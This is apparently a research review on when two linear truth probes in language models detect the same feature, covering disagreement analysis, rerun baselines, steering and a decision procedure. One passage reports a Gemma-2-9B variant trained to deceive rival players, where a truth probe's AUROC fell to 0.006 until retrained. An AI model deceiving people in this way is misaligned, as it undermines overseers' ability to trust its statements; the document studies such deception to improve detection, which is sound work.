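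In a test on maths problems, some added features reduced accuracy more than others. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a changed verb tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's opinion is the most prominent of the three features to the model.

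### Probable text

Marks and Tegmark tested what probes for likelihood alone would do by training them on texts that state no facts. LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 passages, each ending in either the most probable token or the 100th most probable, and the probes learned to distinguish the two kinds of ending.

Probes trained on text probability were accurate on Spanish translations, where truth and log probability have a correlation of 0.95. They fell below chance on some other datasets, especially where the correlation is negative. If such a probe scores below 50% on a dataset where a truth probe scores 96%, they must disagree on more than 46% of the statements. We expect these statements to include probable falsehoods, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", and improbable truths, such as "The city of Paris is not in Japan".

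*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) offers some evidence that ordinary truth probes don't depend on likelihood to this extent. It introduces a dataset in which true and false statements have similar perplexity, with the false ones often lower. Classifiers trained on it performed about as well as those trained on an older dataset without this control.

Changing the model's behaviour with a probe's direction doesn't show which probe tracks truth if the probes agree on the test statements. Marks and Tegmark added the mass-mean direction for likelihood to LLaMA-2-13B's activations to make the model treat false Spanish translations as true. This scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is full success, close to the 0.77 for the direction trained on cities. They suggest that the likelihood direction may have worked because nearly all true translations are also probable. A better test would use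 statements for which truth and likelihood conflict.

### Truth, self-judgement and the prescribed answer

More recent experiments create such conflicts deliberately. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asks whether probes that predict a model's correctness follow the facts or the model's opinion of its own answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample eight answers to each maths or film question, and keep one right and one wrong answer where both occur.
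2. Record the activations at the end of each answer.
3. Ask the model in a separate prompt whether the answer is correct, and keep only questions where it is fairly sure about both answers.
4. Test the probes on the conflicts, which are right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses.

A probe for correctness should rank right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed, and a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse. Lu built a direction from the difference between right answers that the model endorsed and wrong answers that it rejected. After the early layers, this direction usually ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher, as a probe for self-judgement would. A direction fitted only to the correctness labels did the same in all eight tests, which covered four models and two changes of domain.

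The algebra is similar to that for negated statements. In Lu's simplified model, the first direction is the sum of a correctness part and a self-judgement part. These parts reinforce each other on ordinary answers but oppose each other on conflicts, where the longer part determines the average ranking.

Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the probe. Self-judgement may be enough for someone who wants to know what the model believes, but not for someone who wants to catch its mistakes. The conflicts are a selected set of answers, so they don't show how often the two differ in normal use.

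In Jayabahu's game with a secret bit, the feature that competes with truth is the answer the task prescribes, which is the true bit on ally trials and the opposite bit on rival trials. Training a probe on ally trials therefore gives the same probe whether the labels are true bits or prescribed answers. On rival trials, the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer always add up to 1. For a version of Gemma-2-9B rewarded during training for deceiving rivals, the AUROC for truth was 0.006.

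Jayabahu then added rival trials with truth labels to the training data, and the AUROC rose to 1.000. The new probe also had about twice as many training examples, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the conflicts. Still, the result suggests that statements on which probes disagree can be labelled and used to train the next probe, as well as for diagnosis.

### How many labels does it take to choose?

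When two probes give opposite true/false verdicts, exactly one of them is right. Labels for these statements therefore tell us which probe is more accurate, while labels for the rest can't, because there the probes are right or wrong together. If the probes disagree on a fraction d of the statements and A is right on a fraction p of those, then

A's accuracy − B's accuracy = d(2p − 1).

If the probes disagree on d = 7% of statements and A is right on p = 70% of those, then only A is right on 4.9% of all statements and only B is right on 2.1%, so A's accuracy is 2.8 percentage points higher.

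The number of labels needed depends on how sure we want to be. The last column assumes that we label statements at random, of which only 7% are disagreements:

| Goal | Labels from the region | Labels at random |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better probe by majority, with 95% probability | 15 | about 210 |
| Have an 80% chance of a significant difference (5% level) | about 50 | about 700 |

If A is right on 35 of 50 labelled disagreements, the 95% interval for its accuracy lead runs from 1.0 to 4.6 percentage points. A smaller lead takes more labels to detect but matters less. If A were right on only 55% of the disagreements, its lead would be 0.7 points, and we would need to label nearly 800 disagreements for the same chance of a significant result.

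*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) bases a training method on this idea. The method trains several classifiers to fit the same labelled data while making their predictions on unlabelled new data nearly independent of one another. It then obtains labels for the examples on which they differ most and keeps the most accurate classifier. Sixteen labels were enough to choose between two classifiers, and sometimes one was. For example, if one classifier recognises cows and another recognises grass, a single labelled picture of a cow in a desert is enough to tell which one recognises cows.

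Labeling only the statements where the probes differ most takes fewer labels, but it can bias an estimate of the accuracy gap. Probe A might be right on most of the confident disagreements and wrong on most of the others. The formula for the gap requires a random sample of all the disagreements.

As Lee, Yao and Finn point out, a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on everything but use the same features. The method therefore aims for independent predictions rather than complete disagreement. If two probes disagree on nearly all the statements, the first thing to check is whether one probe's sign is flipped.

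### Errors that both probes make

Statements that both probes get wrong all fall outside the disagreement region. In the example above, the statements in the region that A gets right make up 4.9% of all statements. The probes agree on the other 93%, and A could be right on anywhere from none to all of those. Its accuracy could therefore be as low as 4.9% or as high as 97.9%, and A would still be 2.8 points better than B.

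Two probes are likely to make the same errors when they follow the same prominent feature. If both classified the LIAR statements by political leaning, for example, they would never disagree. Adding more probes may not help. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes, and their ensembles did better on some datasets but weren't reliable. One version reversed any probe that agreed with the current ensemble on half of the examples or fewer. If most of the probes follow political leaning, this rule strengthens its influence on the ensemble.

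Finding errors that both probes make requires labeling statements on which they agree. If the probes are right about 100 such statements chosen at random, their error rate across all the statements on which they agree is probably below about 4%. Another option is to add a probe for a feature they may be tracking instead of truth, such as likelihood, and examine the statements on which it disagrees with both. This can reveal only features that someone thought to test.

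In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) show what a disagreement subset can reveal and what it leaves out. They trained probes to predict from a question whether a language model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read a different model's activations for the same question. On the full test sets, the probes that read the model's own activations had little or no consistent advantage.

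But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions, so a probe could do well by predicting the other model's success. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes, without retraining them, on only the questions that just one of the models answered correctly. Probes that read the model's own activations now had a significant advantage in all nine comparisons for factual questions, but still had no significant advantage for maths.

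The effect was modest. In a version that also included a larger model, the average advantage for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 0.000 AUROC on all questions to 0.018 on the subset. Both kinds of probe also scored much lower on the subset than on the full set, so their subset scores don't measure general performance.

This subset differs from the disagreement region of two truth probes. Ashuach and colleagues selected questions by whether two models answered them correctly, which requires labels and leaves out every question that both models get wrong. Two probes can both be wrong about a question in this subset. If we instead select statements that the probes classify oppositely, exactly one probe is right about each, so their accuracies must add up to 100%. B's 30% accuracy in the labelling example is therefore no evidence that B is inverted, since B might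 be right on nearly everything outside the disagreement region.

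## When should two probes count as the same feature?

Two probes count as the same feature under a behavioural criterion if, over a stated range of inputs, they agree well above chance and disagree no more than two runs of the same method would.

### The rerun baseline

Training one method on different samples of statements produces slightly different probes, which sometimes disagree. If two such probes disagree on 6% of new statements, a 6% disagreement between probes from two methods is no evidence of two features. If probes from the same method disagree on only 0.5%, the same 6% is strong evidence of a difference. No fixed cutoff, such as 95% agreement, works in both cases.

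To measure this baseline, we can train ten probes with method A and ten with method B, each on its own random sample of facts and with its own random seed. Changing only the seed isn't enough for logistic regression. We then test all twenty probes on facts that none of them has seen. This gives 45 pairs of A probes, 45 pairs of B probes and 100 mixed pairs. The excess disagreement is

excess = mixed disagreement − average of the two within-method disagreements.

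To see what this measures, take a single statement and let a be the probability that a run of method A outputs "true", and b the same for method B. Two A runs disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), two B runs with probability 2b(1 − b), and a mixed pair with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). The excess is therefore

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) − a(1 − a) − b(1 − b) = (a − b)².

It is zero only if both methods are equally likely to output "true" for that statement. Here is an invented example:

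| Test set | Two A runs disagree | Two B runs disagree | Mixed pair disagrees | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 5% | 7% | 6.5% | 0.5 points |
| Negated | 4% | 6% | 40% | 35 points |

The baseline has to come from the same test set as the comparison, because reruns that agree on familiar statements may disagree on new ones.

Subtracting the average of the two methods' rerun disagreements matters when one method is unstable. In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues with the character Alice, almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion instead of the right answer. Suppose that 24 of 50 did so, that every probe perfectly predicted what it had learned, and that Alice was wrong on the half of the texts about companies and right on the rest. Two CCS probes would then disagree on about 25.5% of the texts on average, and a PCA probe that was always right would disagree with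 a CCS probe on 24%. Compared only with the CCS reruns, PCA looks like one more run of CCS. But PCA's own reruns would never disagree, so the average rerun disagreement is about 12.7%, and the excess is 24 − 12.7, or about 11 points. A plot of the agreement between every pair of CCS runs would also show the two groups of probes.

A permutation test can check whether an excess is larger than chance would produce. It shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the twenty probes many times and counts how often the shuffled excess is at least as large as the real one. But a nonsignificant result may only mean that the test was too small. To claim that two methods are the same, we should choose a tolerance in advance, such as 2 points, and require the whole confidence interval for the excess to lie below it. The bootstrap for this interval should resample both facts and probes, because the 100 mixed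 pairs come from only twenty probes. It should also leave out pairs of a probe and its own copy.

The two probes must also agree more often than chance. If both methods gave random verdicts, every pair of probes would disagree on half of the statements. The excess disagreement would then be zero, and two useless methods would count as the same feature. Cohen's kappa rules this out because it would be about 0 in this case.

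### Agreement does not chain

Probes A and C may agree on only 90% of the statements even if each agrees with probe B on 95%. Each probe labels a statement either true or false, so A and C disagree on the statements where exactly one of them disagrees with B. That is 10% of the statements if A and C differ from B on separate statements, and none if they differ from B on the same ones.

Small differences between probes can add up. In a row of 21 probes, each could agree with the next on 95% of the statements while the first and last disagree on every statement. Logit correlations can also fall across a series of probes. If the logits of probes A and B have a correlation of 0.95, and so do those of B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.805 (2 × 0.95² − 1).

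Some definitions of sameness avoid this problem. Klabunde and colleagues describe two networks' activations as equivalent if a transformation from a chosen group, such as the rotations, turns one into the other. Two rotations in a row are also a rotation, so this kind of equivalence always chains. Agreement above a threshold has no such property, and how many features we count depends on the grouping rule. With A–B and B–C at 95%, A–C at 90% and a threshold of 95%, three common rules give:

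| Rule | Groups |
|---|---|
| Any chain of agreeing pairs joins its members | A, B and C together |
| Every pair in a group must agree | A and B, with C alone, or B and C, with A alone |
| Every member must agree with one central probe | A, B and C together, around B |

The second rule best matches the claim that any probe in a group could replace any other, but it may allow several groupings, as it does here. The central-probe rule is a reasonable compromise because it guarantees that any two members agree on at least 90%. The lowest agreement between any two members of a group is worth reporting, whichever rule is used.

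### When agreement hides a difference

Two probes may classify statements alike and still have very different effects when we add their directions to a model's activations. The steering scores that Marks and Tegmark report for probes trained on cities show this for Spanish translations (0 is no effect and 1 is full success):

| Model | Change | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | false to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
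| LLaMA-2-13B | true to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | false to true | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | true to false | 0.99 | 0.89 |

They describe the probes' accuracies on these translations as very similar but don't report how often the probes agree. Some of the gap could therefore correspond to differences in the probes' predictions, but a small example shows that it doesn't have to.

Suppose that truth sets the first of two activations to 1 or −1 and leaves the second at 0. Another feature, unrelated to truth, either adds 0.5 to both activations or subtracts 0.5 from both. Mass-mean probing gives weights of (2, 0). Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights gives weights along (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the unrelated feature. Both probes classify every statement correctly, so they agree on all of them.

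To make a false statement look true, Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it raises the probe's logit from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. The average false statement is at (−1, 0). For the mass-mean probe, we add (2, 0) and get (1, 0), the average true statement. For logistic regression, we add (1, −1) and get (0, −1). The logistic regression probe gives this point the same logit as a true statement, but no true statement in the data has these activations. A later layer that depended on the first activation would receive only half of the change.

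A difference in steering therefore shows that one probe is worse at changing the model, not that the two probes detect different things. The size of the gap also seems to depend on the model, since in the table it almost disappears for false statements in LLaMA-2-70B and reverses for true ones.

Ying and colleagues found a similar separation between detecting and steering. The narrow directions that improved Llama-8B's answers mainly made wrong answers less probable. The general direction made both right and wrong answers more probable, but raised the wrong ones more. The effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. So a direction that detects truth in every domain may have little to do with how the model chooses its answers.

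### When disagreement overstates a difference

Two probes can also share a feature and still disagree, because training may mix a general truth direction with one that works only in the training domain. Suppose each probe's logit is the sum of a shared part and a narrow part. On a new topic, the shared part is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while each probe's narrow part is independently 2 or −2 at random. The narrow part is larger, so it always determines the sign of the logit. The probes therefore agree on only half of the statements, and their logits have a correlation of 0.2. If we could remove the narrow parts, the probes would always agree.

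Ying and colleagues tested whether general and narrow directions exist side by side in Llama-3.3-70B. Their procedure repeatedly trains a probe and erases its direction:

1. Train a probe on all domains together.
2. Remove its direction from the activations by projecting them onto the space at right angles to it.
3. Train another probe on what is left, and repeat until there are five directions.
4. Do the same for smaller sets of domains, to remove directions that only some domains share.
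5. Train probes on single domains with the remaining activations.

The first general direction was 85% accurate on logical claims and 100% accurate on insider trading, with the other domains in between. The other four also classified truth well across all domains, although all five are perpendicular to one another. Most of the directions from the last step were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

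Two probes that disagree on a new topic may therefore still partly share a truth feature. We can look for a shared part by removing a general direction from the activations and retesting both probes without retraining them. In the example above, this would lower the correlation from 0.2 to 0. Real activations had at least five general directions, so removing one may not be enough.

Sharing can also be partial. Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time and fitted a model to explain how transfer changed. The model allows any set of domains to have directions in common. The fit assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six domains, and less to directions shared by all domains or specific to one. This result depends on the model's assumption that transfer grows with the amount two domains share, and the data are AUROCs, not agreement rates. If the result is roughly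 right, though, two probes might count as the same feature for definitions and ethics but as different features for fiction.

### Are perpendicular probes one feature or several?

The five general directions resemble Roger's twenty perpendicular CCS directions, which Roger treated as separate truth-like features. Roger concluded that finding the one that matches a model's beliefs might be hard. Combinations of good directions are often good too. Even if we only choose whether to include each of the twenty, there are 2²⁰ combinations (about a million), so picking one takes at least 20 bits of information.

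In a comment on *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, one of the researchers behind CCS wrote that the number of functionally different directions matters more than the total number. If all twenty directions sort statements into roughly the same true and false groups, they are equivalent for that researcher's purposes. Many different boundaries can fit between two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, so we should expect to find many accurate probes even if there is only one feature.

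*From Directions to Cones* (2025) offers a geometric version of the one-feature view. It starts from several perpendicular directions and treats every sum of them with non-negative weights as the same truth concept. These sums form a cone. If the probes have no bias and all the starting directions give a statement a positive logit, every sum does too. Probes from the cone can therefore disagree only on statements where the starting directions already disagree. Negative weights would break this. If two directions give logits of 3 and 2, subtracting the first direction from the second gives a logit of −1.

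Roger also tried to answer this question by erasing directions from the activations. Removing the first CCS direction had barely lowered accuracy, but removing the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements lowered it to about 50% for both CCS and supervised probes. That one direction therefore contained all the information a linear probe could use, which Roger took as a sign that there is functionally just one truth-like feature.

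However, two features would also produce this result. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that explains why: once the true and false statements have the same mean, the best linear predictor is a constant, under losses such as the one logistic regression uses. Suppose two activations are each 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus independent noise. They are separate sources of evidence, so using both is better than using either alone. The difference between the means is (2, 2). Removing that direction leaves only the difference between the two activations, which contains only noise because truth cancels out. A commenter on Roger's post built a dataset of this kind, and a single projection made both sources useless.

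It would be more informative to know how often the twenty probes agree with each other, which Roger doesn't report. If all of them were 92% accurate, any two would agree on 84% to 100% of the statements. Probes that copy one feature would agree on nearly all of them, while probes with independent errors would agree on about 85%. A majority vote would also distinguish the two cases, because it would correct nearly all independent errors and almost no shared ones.

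Even a perfectly accurate direction is weak evidence that a model represents a separate feature. Roger's untrained probes, with signs chosen from the test labels, averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, randomised the network instead of the probe. They simulated inputs that depend on two hidden numbers and trained linear probes to recover those numbers from a network's features. With about 100 features, the probes recovered the numbers almost perfectly even when the network was untrained.

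The networks differed when the features were predicted from the two numbers instead. With 1,024 features, the two numbers explained about 20% of the variation in the untrained network's features, and 99% in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues' warning about counting features by counting accurate probes also applies to truth probes, but their test doesn't apply directly, because they study vision models and truth would explain only a small part of how sentences vary in any network.

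For prediction, perpendicular probes should count as one feature if they meet the behavioural criterion on the stated range. Anyone who claims they are two features should be able to name a kind of statement on which the probes disagree. Roger's concern about beliefs is about inputs outside the tested range, so the way to address it is to test a wider range. For steering, matching predictions are not enough, and we have to compare the effects of steering along each direction.

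### A procedure for deciding

1. **State the claim and the range.** List the kinds of statement, the prompt and the layers. Poulis and colleagues found that the prompt alone can change how well a probe transfers.

2. **Fix signs and thresholds on a reference set.** A sign chosen separately for each test set can hide an inversion, as it would for the probe with an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements.

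3. **Train about ten runs of each method.** Give each run its own facts and seed, and check whether the runs split into groups before averaging them. The CCS probes in the Alice experiment did.

4. **Include test sets that separate truth from its rivals.** Use negated statements, improbable truths, harder tasks and other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes from layers 7 and 25 both rank the statements in cities almost perfectly, but only the later one does well on their negations.

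5. **Compare the methods on each test set separately.** Compute the agreement rate, kappa and the excess over reruns, and resample whole facts for the intervals. A pooled figure can conceal near-total agreement on affirmative statements and frequent disagreement on negated ones.

6. **Check the thresholds before blaming the directions.** A shift in one probe's logits on a new topic can cause disagreement even if both rankings are perfect. If matching the share of "true" verdicts removes the excess, the probes need recalibration, and there is no sign yet of a second feature.

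7. **Group several candidates by a rule chosen in advance.** Require every pair to agree if the claim is that the probes are interchangeable, because agreement doesn't chain.

8. **Look for a shared part if the probes disagree.** Train one probe on all the domains together. Ying and colleagues' joint probe worked on every domain they trained it on, including those between which the separate probes failed to transfer.

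9. **Intervene if the claim is about steering or about what the model uses.** The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 results show that similar accuracy can go with very different effects.

10. **Give one of three verdicts for each kind of statement.** The probes are the same if kappa is high and the interval for the excess lies below the tolerance, and different if that interval lies above it. Otherwise the question is open, and more facts or more runs may settle it.
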